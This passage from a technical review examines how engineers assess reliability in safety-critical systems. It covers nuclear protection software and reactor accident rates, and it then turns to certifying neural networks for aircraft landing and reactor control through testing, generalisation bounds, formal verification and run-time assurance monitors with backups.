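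The calculation depends on whether the secondary system covers the fault. Littlewood and Strigini put the requirement for the protection system as a whole at one failure in 10 million demands. If the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, the secondary may fail in no more than one in 10,000 of the cases where the primary has failed. The secondary did not cover rare faults, so the plant relied on the primary alone for those. If such a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary fails once in 1,000 demands, an unprotected fault occurs once in 10 million years.

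Engineers did extensive statistical testing only after the reactor had its licence. The results supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence. By the testing formula, supporting that figure with 99% confidence requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and the original claim would have required ten times as many.

Relaxing the claim was reasonable because a different kind of system backed up the software. It would have been much harder to defend if the backup had been a second computer. The weaker part of the decision was its timing, because the regulator decided before the most direct evidence arrived. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody stated how confident the regulator was in the figure of one in 1,000, or how confident it needed to be.

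In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), an official study group that included some of the same researchers advised that safety cases should not depend on more than the "quite modest" reliability that engineers can demonstrate for software. The group also rejected claims of very high reliability based on two software systems being completely independent.

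Later designers did not follow this advice closely. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the proposed UK EPR needed a protection system that failed on no more than one demand in a billion, a requirement a hundred times stricter than at Sizewell B. ONR then required the designers to justify revised reliability figures for the separate systems, alone and in combination, and to plan statistical testing and static analysis. At Hinkley Point C, where EDF is building two EPRs, ONR (2024) found that testing played a significant role in justifying the software-based protection system.

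A very cautious figure for software can also distort a plant's risk assessment. Research for ONR warned that software can artificially dominate the results if analysts lack guidance on realistic estimates. Engineers may then overlook a pump or valve that matters more.

### Reactor accidents in service

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to compare targets with experience. The result depends on what counts as a core-melt accident.

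| Events included | Number | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a large release: Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Accidents with severe core damage, which adds Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors with severe core damage, counting three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reactors with any melted fuel, including early and experimental ones | About 12 | 1 in 1,700 |

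Published estimates differ for the same reason. In 2011 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, counted about a dozen damaged reactors in 14,400 reactor-years, or roughly one per 1,200 reactor-years. His list included small plants such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted only Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors. They got about one per 3,600 reactor-years and rounded it to one per 5,000, which implies a major accident somewhere in the world every 10 to 20 years.

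Critics compare such figures with the industry's calculations. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and operators often calculate lower figures for their own plants. The critics conclude that the calculations leave out important causes, such as the flood at Fukushima.

Operators and their trade bodies count three major accidents and argue that the average accident rate is a poor guide to the risk at today's plants. Chernobyl's design had serious flaws that other reactors did not share, the containment at Three Mile Island held nearly all the radioactive material, and the industry made changes after each accident. The dates give this argument some support, because two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the 16,000 since. But even if the risk had never changed, there would have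 been about a 10% chance of at least two of the three happening that early.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% range runs from about one in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000, which includes the target of one in 10,000 for existing plants. The record is harder to reconcile with the target for large releases, which is a limit of one in 100,000. If every reactor had met that limit, the chance of two or more large releases would have been under 2%. Much of the operating experience predates that target, so this is evidence about the historical fleet and may not apply to plants with later improvements.

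The period since Fukushima does not settle the dispute either. Reactors have run for more than 6,000 reactor-years without another core melt, but if Lelieveld's rounded rate were correct, the chance of no core melt in that time would still be nearly 30%.

Aviation has much more data than nuclear power. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. At a little over two hours per flight, that is roughly one fatal accident in 13 million flight hours, from all causes. Three core damage accidents in 20,000 reactor-years come to one in 58 million reactor-hours. Because there are so many flights, a doubling of the airline accident rate would show up within a few years, while a doubling of the reactor rate could go unnoticed for decades.

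## Assessing a learned component: tests, error bounds and proofs

Engineers can check ordinary software against its specification. A learned component gives them much less to check against.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Suppose a company wants a camera system that finds the runway during a landing. Nobody can write down which combinations of a million pixel values show a runway. Developers instead collect thousands of images, have people mark the runway in each, and adjust the numbers in a neural network until its output closely matches the marks. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, explains that data essentially determine how such a component behaves, while classical software follows written instructions.

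The written requirement may be only that the system must detect the runway in daylight from four nautical miles away. The images used to develop the system then define the rest of the specification. If none of them shows snow on the runway, the developers have in effect left snow out of the specification, perhaps without noticing.

DO-178C requires engineers to trace code to requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) points out that they cannot trace any one of a neural network's millions of parameters to a requirement. Test coverage also loses most of its meaning. A network's program consists largely of repeated multiplications and additions, so a test with a single image can run nearly every line and could come close to meeting the level C target of running every statement.

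Learned components also make errors when nothing has broken. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources:

- **Approximation error:** no network of the chosen type can represent the right function exactly.
- **Estimation error:** the training set is only a sample of what the network will meet.
- **Optimisation error:** training stops at a network that is not the best one available.

All three produce faults that are systematic, because every copy of the network has them. Developers of an image network expect some errors to remain, so they cannot argue that the network is probably perfect, though the programmer of a short shutdown program might argue that about the program.

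### A hazard analysis for a landing camera

Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their paper includes a notional FHA for an aircraft that lands with the help of a camera.

| Function | Failure | Grade | Limit per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide the aircraft's attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |
| Provide heading | Loss of heading | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |
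| Provide location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Determine height above ground | Loss of the estimate | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Detect the runway | Runway not detected | Major | 1 in 10,000 |

Only the last function uses a learned component. The network marks the four corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software then tracks the corners from one image to the next, calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them, and checks whether the results are plausible. If the network misses the runway, the aircraft can still use satellite navigation and, at some airports, a radio landing beam, so the failure is only major.

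That grade depends on the other guidance working. At an airport without a landing beam, failing to detect the runway during a loss of satellite signals could deserve a higher grade. The table also has no row for a runway detected in the wrong place, which could draw the aircraft off its path. The plausibility checks should catch this, so a full analysis would need to grade their failure too. The limit for the major failure is ten times looser than the FAA's for large aeroplanes. These simplifications are reasonable in an illustration, but a real applicant would have to deal with them.

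The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the severity grade. By the usual formula, showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline flew about 400 flights a week, so it could complete that many in 75 weeks by running the camera system without letting it guide the aircraft. If the network instead supplied the pitch angle, the airline would have to show a rate of one in a billion, which would take three billion approaches, or more than 140,000 years.

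The test set in the paper is much smaller, with 3,488 images from nine flights that the developers did not use for training. If each flight counts as one approach and all nine succeed, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 28% of approaches.

### From errors per image to failures per approach

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a network gets one image in a million wrong and its errors are independent, it makes an error about every nine hours.

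But the errors are not independent, because successive images are nearly identical. If glare hides the runway in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the errors come in bursts of 30 seconds, or 900 images. The same error rate then produces one burst about every 8,300 hours.

Whether this helps depends on how the rest of the system handles the errors. The table compares two networks during a two-minute approach, each of which gets one image in 1,000 wrong.

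| | Independent errors | Errors in 30-second bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong images per approach | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Approaches with at least one wrong image | 97% | 1 in 250 |
| Approaches that lose the runway for over half a second | Practically none | 1 in 250 |

The landing system's tracker can probably bridge a few missing images but not 30 seconds of them. With errors in bursts, the system would lose the runway on one approach in 250, which is 40 times the limit in the FHA, while the network with independent errors might easily meet that limit. An engineer cannot tell the two networks apart from the error rate per image alone. If a single wrong image could cause harm, the bursts would be an advantage, because they leave most approaches free of errors.

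A second camera beside the first would not help much, because the same glare would blind both. Testers should therefore count failures per approach and record how long each failure lasts.

### Testing weighted by expected use

Failure rates vary with conditions, so testers need an operational profile, which describes how often the system will meet each condition. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use and add the results. The figures below are invented.

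| Condition | Failure rate | Share of approaches on the original routes | Share on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 75% |
| Haze | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 20% |
| Low sun ahead | 1 in 50 | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **3 in 10,000** | **12 in 10,000** |

Low sun causes two-thirds of the failures on the original routes, although it affects only one approach in 100. The same network's overall failure rate is four times higher on the new routes. Conditions that nobody tested are harder to account for. If one approach in 1,000 meets snow and the network has never encountered any, a cautious engineer would assume it always fails in snow, which adds 10 failures per 10,000 approaches.

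Xwing's engineers reduce this problem by training on every runway the aircraft should use, including those at 65 airports the airline serves and at the alternates. They call this "healthy" overfitting, since memorising those runways does no harm if the aircraft never lands anywhere else. This is a sensible way to make the training data resemble actual use, but the evidence weakens when the airline adds an airport or an existing one repaints its runway.

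In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same weighting on a much finer scale. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, then estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell and what proportion of that cell the network misclassifies. Combining the two estimates gives the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. Because they examine variations around known inputs, they can find weaknesses that the collected images alone would miss. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

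The method requires a good estimate of the operational profile, which is difficult for images because so many are possible. It also requires the right answer for each artificial input, so the cells must be small enough to assume that all inputs in a cell have the same right answer. Even a perfect result would give only a probability of error per input, so engineers would still have to work out how errors cluster during an approach.

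Dong and colleagues also distinguish testing to measure reliability from testing to find faults. A team that looks for difficult images will find more failures than the aircraft would meet in service, so it cannot use the raw count as a failure rate. It can correct for this by weighting each test by how often such a case occurs.

Durand and colleagues combine the two kinds of testing in a simulator. Their algorithm concentrates on cases near the boundary between success and failure, fits a simple model of where the failures lie, and weights the failures by how often the aircraft would be in each situation. In their demonstration, they varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. They stopped the search early, after 33 iterations, to show what an applicant could do about a poor result. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit.

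They suggest either using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit, or improving the network. If the developers improve the network, the testers should describe the failures to them in general terms and withhold the failed images, because the developers might otherwise train the network just to pass the test. They also recommend real flights to check the simulated boundary.

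Searching this way saves much simulation, but the result depends on the fitted model and on how realistic the simulator is. The estimate also seems to be the chance of failure at one randomly drawn position, whereas the limit applies to a whole approach, so an applicant would have to convert one into the other.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the data its developers have. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using such bounds in hazard calculations, because a measured error rate may be too optimistic. A typical bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has the form:

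true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

Here H is the set of networks that training could have produced, D is the training data, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. In a simple textbook version, with N possible networks and n independent examples, f is √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n)).

An image network with 13,000 parameters is tiny, but if each parameter takes up 32 bits, there are 2^416,000 possible networks, and ln N is about 288,000. With the 23,442 real images in Xwing's training set and a δ of 5%, f is about 2.5. The true error is then at most the measured error plus 250 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing f to one in 10,000 would take about 14 trillion images. A tighter bound, for networks that make no errors in training, would still require 2.9 billion.

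The same formula gives a much better result when developers finish the network before anyone tests it on new data. N is then 1, and with 3,488 independent test images, f is 2.1 percentage points. If the developers try 100 networks on those images and keep the best, f rises to 3.3 points. This is a good reason for Xwing's policy of having a separate certification team hold the test images and return only the results. But two percentage points is still 200 times one in 10,000, and the images are far from independent because they come from only nine flights.

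Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that classical bounds fail for deep networks, which could fit almost any data yet often perform well on new inputs. Newer bounds ranked networks in roughly the right order but were still orders of magnitude above the measured error. Researchers have since obtained bounds of a few per cent for networks that read handwritten digits. These bounds are an advance in theory but are still hundreds of times too high for the runway detector.

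All these bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the data. Kaindl and Kramer recognise that their own procedure can undermine this assumption, because when a bound is too high, developers add training data, especially unusual cases, and the training set may then no longer resemble ordinary use. For now, bounds can help developers choose between networks, but direct testing provides much stronger evidence for a safety case.

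### How a proof about a network works

In formal verification, engineers give a tool a network, a range of inputs and a condition that the output should satisfy. The tool tries either to prove that the output satisfies the condition for every input in the range or to find a counterexample.

Many neural networks use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a network has two such neurons, one receiving x and the other −x, and adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

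Each neuron's output can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so adding the two upper bounds shows only that the sum is at most 2. The tool therefore splits the range of x at zero. When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, and when x is negative, the first does. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the condition.

A network with 300 neurons could require up to 2^300 cases, far too many to check one by one. Modern tools instead calculate limits for large groups of cases at once and split a group only when its limits are too loose.

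### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that gives turn instructions to unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables, and together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It uses the distance between the two aircraft, their directions and their speeds to score five possible instructions: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

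In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verification tool, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network should not advise that no turn is needed when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took days, and others never finished.

The tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of a property and an ACAS Xu network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

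Even a complete set of proofs would not have shown that the aircraft avoid each other. Each of the ten properties concerns a single instruction, whereas a collision depends on a series of instructions as both aircraft move. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters in which the networks issued the instructions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flew straight. They still found encounters that ended in a collision under these favourable conditions. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, because the ten properties did not include collision avoidance, the system's main purpose.

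In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues, several of whom had contributed to that year's white paper, proposed a hybrid design. The aircraft uses the networks where engineers have proved that the networks' advice is consistent with the original tables, and keeps part of the tables for the rest. This saves less memory than using the networks alone but avoids relying on a network where the proof fails. The design is possible because the tables are a complete specification for the networks, but nobody has a similar table of correct answers for every possible image of a runway.

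### What the tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the range was the same in 2026. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier. Some questions about it allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Size is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a proof is, and a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that verification tools can prove much about it.

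The tool α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. The organisers chose one set of 60 questions about image classifiers to include many hard cases, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, more than any other tool.

One set of questions comes from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. Its networks estimate a component's remaining life from sensor readings and have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. The questions include whether the estimate stays within an expected range and whether it moves in a consistent direction as the readings change. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving that the property held in 45 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 17.

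Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal tools worked only on small, simple networks and could not scale to real aerospace models. The Collins result suggests their assessment is now too pessimistic for some maintenance functions, but it is still fair for a landing camera. The competition's version of YOLO, a type of object detector, takes images only 52 pixels square, and its creators replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

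The tools can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although it was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed if no tool does.

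Rounding is another problem because many tools treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round the result of each calculation. Near the edge of a permitted range, a small rounding difference can decide whether an input is a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that another program can check. This would help catch errors in the tools, but the proof must also account for the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer.

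### Why resistance to small changes is not correctness

Most proofs about image networks concern robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Robustness is useful against sensor noise and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. A proof of robustness does not show that the answer is right, because a network that reports a runway in every image is also robust.

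Researchers count an image towards "certified accuracy" only if the network classifies it correctly and they can prove that small changes to the image will not alter the answer. The 2026 competition included networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier. These networks classify small pictures of animals and vehicles, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to each pixel value | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust |
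|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Ordinary networks get well over 95% of these pictures right, so making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. The proofs also cover only tiny changes to images that somebody has already collected and labelled. Fog or a low sun can alter pixels in a camera image by far more than 8.

Dong and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no test of robustness is misleading for a whole network, since hardly any network can resist every small change to every image. They prefer to estimate how common the harmful changes are. This approach suits natural disturbances, which are not aimed at a network's weak points, but it offers less protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one harmful change.

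Proofs can come closer to the actual function when the inputs have a physical meaning. One network in the competition steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Researchers attached it to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. They can then analyze the controller's behavior across a range of positions instead of pixel values. The result applies only to generated images, so somebody must still show that these are realistic enough.

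### Learned models in reactor control

Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory examined whether a reactor control system should rely on individual predictions from a network. They used a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled test reactor. In the simulated accidents, one of its two main coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. The network uses the coolant flow and the temperature above the core to estimate the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel, which the control system cannot observe directly. The estimate helps operators decide what to do. The researchers count it as correct if it is within 10°C.

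The DARE method compares each new case with the training data. It multiplies the network's success rate on the training data by a closeness score, which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the nearest examples become less similar. If the network is right on 98% of its training data, an average closeness of 0.9 gives a result of 0.88, and an average closeness of 0.1 gives about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the control system would accept the network's prediction in the first case and use another method in the second.

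The researchers trained the network on 125 simulated accidents in which the fuel reached at most 698°C. They then prepared three sets of 255 accidents: one similar to the training data, one with cooler fuel, and one in which the fuel reached 728°C. The hot cases matter most for safety, but the training data gives the least support for predictions about them. Rejecting those predictions keeps operators from relying on a guess but leaves them without an estimate when they may need one most.

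Shorthill and colleagues measure this trade-off with two rates. Suppose a network makes 900 correct predictions and 100 wrong ones, and the filter accepts 800 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The filter has rejected 11% of the correct predictions (100 ÷ 900), and 0.6% of the predictions it accepted are wrong (5 ÷ 805). A stricter threshold would normally reduce the second rate and increase the first.

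The DARE score should not be used directly as a failure probability in a fault tree. It depends on settings that the engineers choose, including how far from a training example they consider a prediction credible, and the researchers did not investigate how to choose the threshold for a real application. The training data also came from a simulation. If the simulator gives the wrong fuel temperature for a certain flow, a prediction from a real reactor reading could be wrong and still score highly because the reading closely matches the training data.

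The two engineering teams disagree about how much the training data matter. Durand and colleagues consider tracking the data good practice but not critical for certification, because a separate test set measures the finished network's performance. Shorthill and colleagues treat the training data as the main evidence for each prediction. A test set is the better basis for an overall failure rate, but operators cannot use it to judge whether to believe a particular estimate during an accident that no test covered.

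## Limiting what a learned component can cause: monitors and backups

If engineers cannot show that a learned component almost never makes a dangerous mistake, they can try to make its mistakes harmless. In run-time assurance, a conventional monitor checks where the component is taking the system, and a simpler backup takes over before the result becomes dangerous.

The US Air Force already uses run time assurance to protect pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS relies on the aircraft's path and the terrain, so the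 same method could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

### From the safe region to the switch

The basic design is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and quote Lui Sha's later description of the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

Engineers first define the safe region, which contains only the states from which the system can still avoid an accident. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but it is outside the safe region because it can no longer avoid crashing. If the brakes can slow a car by *a* metres per second every second, its highest safe speed at a distance of *d* metres from the wall is √(2*ad*). For *a* = 8 and *d* = 25, that is 20 metres per second.

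The monitor then predicts whether the next command would take the system out of this region. For a simple system, engineers can calculate the region in advance. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state the command would lead to. It accepts the command if the manoeuvre would stay within the limits and end somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise.

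The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. If the monitor and brakes need 0.3 seconds to react, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 6 metres before braking, so the monitor must act at 31 metres instead of 25. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a similar rule for a controller that must limit an angle. Its monitor predicts one step ahead and switches to the backup below the angle at which the backup would already be pushing as hard as it can.

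Designers also decide when the learned component may resume control. If it resumes as soon as the system is back in the safe region, control can switch back and forth and wear out equipment. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently. Their version returns control to the network and retrains it during operation. Retraining may improve the network, but earlier test results no longer describe it.

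### The ASTM F3269 practice

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a practice for aircraft, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft and covers any "complex function" not built to the usual aviation standards. Four conventional parts surround that function: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a recovery function (the backup) and a switch.

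ASTM has designers set an inner and an outer limit. Crossing the inner limit activates the backup, and crossing the outer limit means the protection has failed. The gap between them must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Designers must also determine the conditions in which the protection works. If a monitor works only in visibility above 800 metres and its backup only at heights above 30 metres, the aircraft may use the learned component only when both conditions hold. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, say designers must provide another monitor or backup for any conditions not covered, or forbid operation in them.

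The conventional parts need the assurance level that the learned function would otherwise have needed. If the learned function's failure could be catastrophic, the conventional parts need level A. ASTM adds that designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

### Trials on a reactor model and an F-16

*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) tests a learned controller on a simulated pressurised water reactor. As demand for electricity changes, the controller adds water or neutron-absorbing boron to the coolant. It must keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within 5 percentage points of a target.

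The network learned to imitate a slower controller that takes up to a minute per decision. At every step, a monitor simulates the network's proposed commands over the next 30 minutes. If they would break the limit, the slower controller takes over. The table gives the share of 48-hour runs that never broke the limit, with ranges for four versions of the network.

| Test | Network alone | With monitor and backup |
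|---|---|---|
| 500 runs similar to the training data | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% |
| 175 runs with unfamiliar, abrupt changes in demand | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% |

The monitor kept most of the unfamiliar runs within the limit and rejected the network's commands on only about 3% of steps. But roughly one run in 70 still broke the limit, although the slower backup controller alone would have completed them all. A forecast that is safe for 30 minutes does not guarantee that the reactor can stay within the limit afterwards. The check also depends on an accurate model of the reactor. And the backup is slower and more complicated than the network, the reverse of the recommended Simplex design, which could be a problem on a plant's smaller computers.

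The aircraft trial used the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and position. The system blends in the backup manoeuvre gradually as the aircraft nears a limit. It kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot tried to exceed them.

By the usual testing formula, 14 successes show only, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than about 19% of such scenarios. A pilot trying to break the limits is a harder test than ordinary flying, so the result is more encouraging than that figure suggests. However, these flights are not direct evidence about a learned controller, because the system was supervising a person.

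### How good the monitor must be

Suppose a network guides an aircraft during landing, and an uncaught error would be catastrophic. The probability of such an error must not exceed one in a billion per approach. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 approaches, the monitor and backup together may fail to handle no more than one in 100,000 of those errors (1/1,000,000,000 ÷ 1/10,000). An equal split would let the monitor miss one error in 200,000 and the backup fail on another one in 200,000.

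This calculation holds only if the monitor and backup fail independently of the network's errors. Suppose one in ten of those errors happens in fog, and the monitor misses all of the errors in fog because it uses the same camera. The aircraft then has an uncaught error once in 100,000 approaches (1/10,000 × 1/10), which is 10,000 times the limit. Improving the monitor in clear weather does not lower this rate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning about safety filters that share a corrupted camera stream with the planner they supervise. A monitor that uses radar and satellite navigation is much less likely to fail in fog.

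Engineers cannot confirm from ordinary flying that the monitor is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one error in 100,000, they would need to see it catch about 300,000 errors without missing any. At one error per 10,000 approaches, that would take three billion approaches, as many as they would need to test the whole system directly.

A monitor therefore reduces testing only if engineers can verify it by analysis or deliberately produce errors for it to catch. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a scripted controller replaces the network to produce such errors in some of the tests of collision avoidance and position limits. Engineers can script many errors this way, but they may not resemble the errors a network makes in fog.

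### When the monitor has nothing to check against

Auto GCAS can compare the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. A camera image comes with no such reference.

Where a full specification exists, engineers can check a network against it and override the network's errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied the hybrid of network and table that engineers had proposed for ACAS Xu to two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They tested the network on every entry in the original tables and stored the entries it got wrong in a table that the system consults before the network. In the best designs, the network alone was right on at least 97% of entries, and the combination was right on all of them. This guarantee covers only the entries in the original tables, so the designers must still deal with values that fall between them.

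For a landing camera, the monitor can instead check what the network's output implies. If the runway corners it reports imply that the aircraft moved 500 metres sideways in one second, something is wrong. But this check would not catch a network that steadily mistakes a taxiway for the runway beside it. Comparing the implied position with satellite navigation could catch that error, as long as the satellite signal is available and accurate enough.

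### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another option is a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. For images, such detectors are usually learned too, so they can also fail on inputs that their developers did not foresee. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they had trained on.

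If developers calibrate the alarm's threshold so that 1% of successful runs trigger it, they can expect about 1% false alarms in similar conditions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that this kind of calibration does not guarantee that the alarm will detect failures.

Some learned monitors can be verified. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a network to mark out a safe region, then formally proves that the backup controller keeps the system inside it. This is a good answer to the objection that learned monitors can't be trusted, but the method requires known equations of motion, and no such equations describe everything a camera might see.

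### Do separately trained networks make the same errors?

A second network could check the first. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) suggest using three or more networks with different designs, training data and development teams. They argue that standards might treat simultaneous errors in all of them as a safe fault if the networks work independently, but they don't measure whether the networks do.

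The available measurements are discouraging. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared image classifiers and found that they misclassified the same images far more often than their accuracy alone would predict, even when the networks had different architectures. The overlap between the errors of networks and people was only slightly above chance. A 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

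Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that the errors of image networks became less correlated as their training methods diverged. None of these studies used runway images, so an applicant would have to measure how much its own networks' errors overlap. Until then, multiplying their error rates is no more justified than it was for conventional programs written by separate teams. Morikawa and Matsubara's other suggestion, giving each network a different kind of input, is more promising because fog affects a camera and a radar differently.

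### Time, a safe place to go, and false alarms

A backup needs a safe state to bring the system to. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, while an aeroplane can fly in circles over a safe area. The aeroplane can circle only while its fuel lasts. A reactor can insert its control rods within seconds, but it still needs cooling long afterwards.

An aircraft also has fewer options as a landing proceeds. Suppose it descends at 4 metres per second, the monitor and controls take three seconds to react, and the aircraft sinks another 10 metres before it starts to climb. It needs 22 metres of height to abandon the landing without touching the ground. Below that height, it needs a backup that can finish the landing.

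*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement that engineers prove the backup safe in advance. The system checks each new backup plan during operation and keeps the last one that passed. In simulations, the system prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers must still verify the checker and its model of the aircraft.

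Switching early leaves more time but causes more false alarms. If the landing monitor raises a false alarm on one in every 100 approaches, there are 100 false alarms for each real error. If each abandoned landing carries a one in 10 million chance of a fatal accident, the false alarms alone use up the whole allowance of one in a billion (1/100 × 1/10,000,000).

False alarms can also lead people to switch a protective system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should not intervene until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

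A weak backup also causes needless interventions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that these monitors accept or reject a command based on what the backup could do next. If the backup can only brake, the monitor will reject a command that leaves the car too close to an obstacle to stop, even if the car could safely steer around it.

### The grade of the learned part

Adding a monitor does not change the severity of flying into the ground. It changes the likely effect of an error by the network alone. The rows in the FHA might then be:

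| Failure | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The network makes an error and the monitor catches it | The aircraft abandons the landing | Major |
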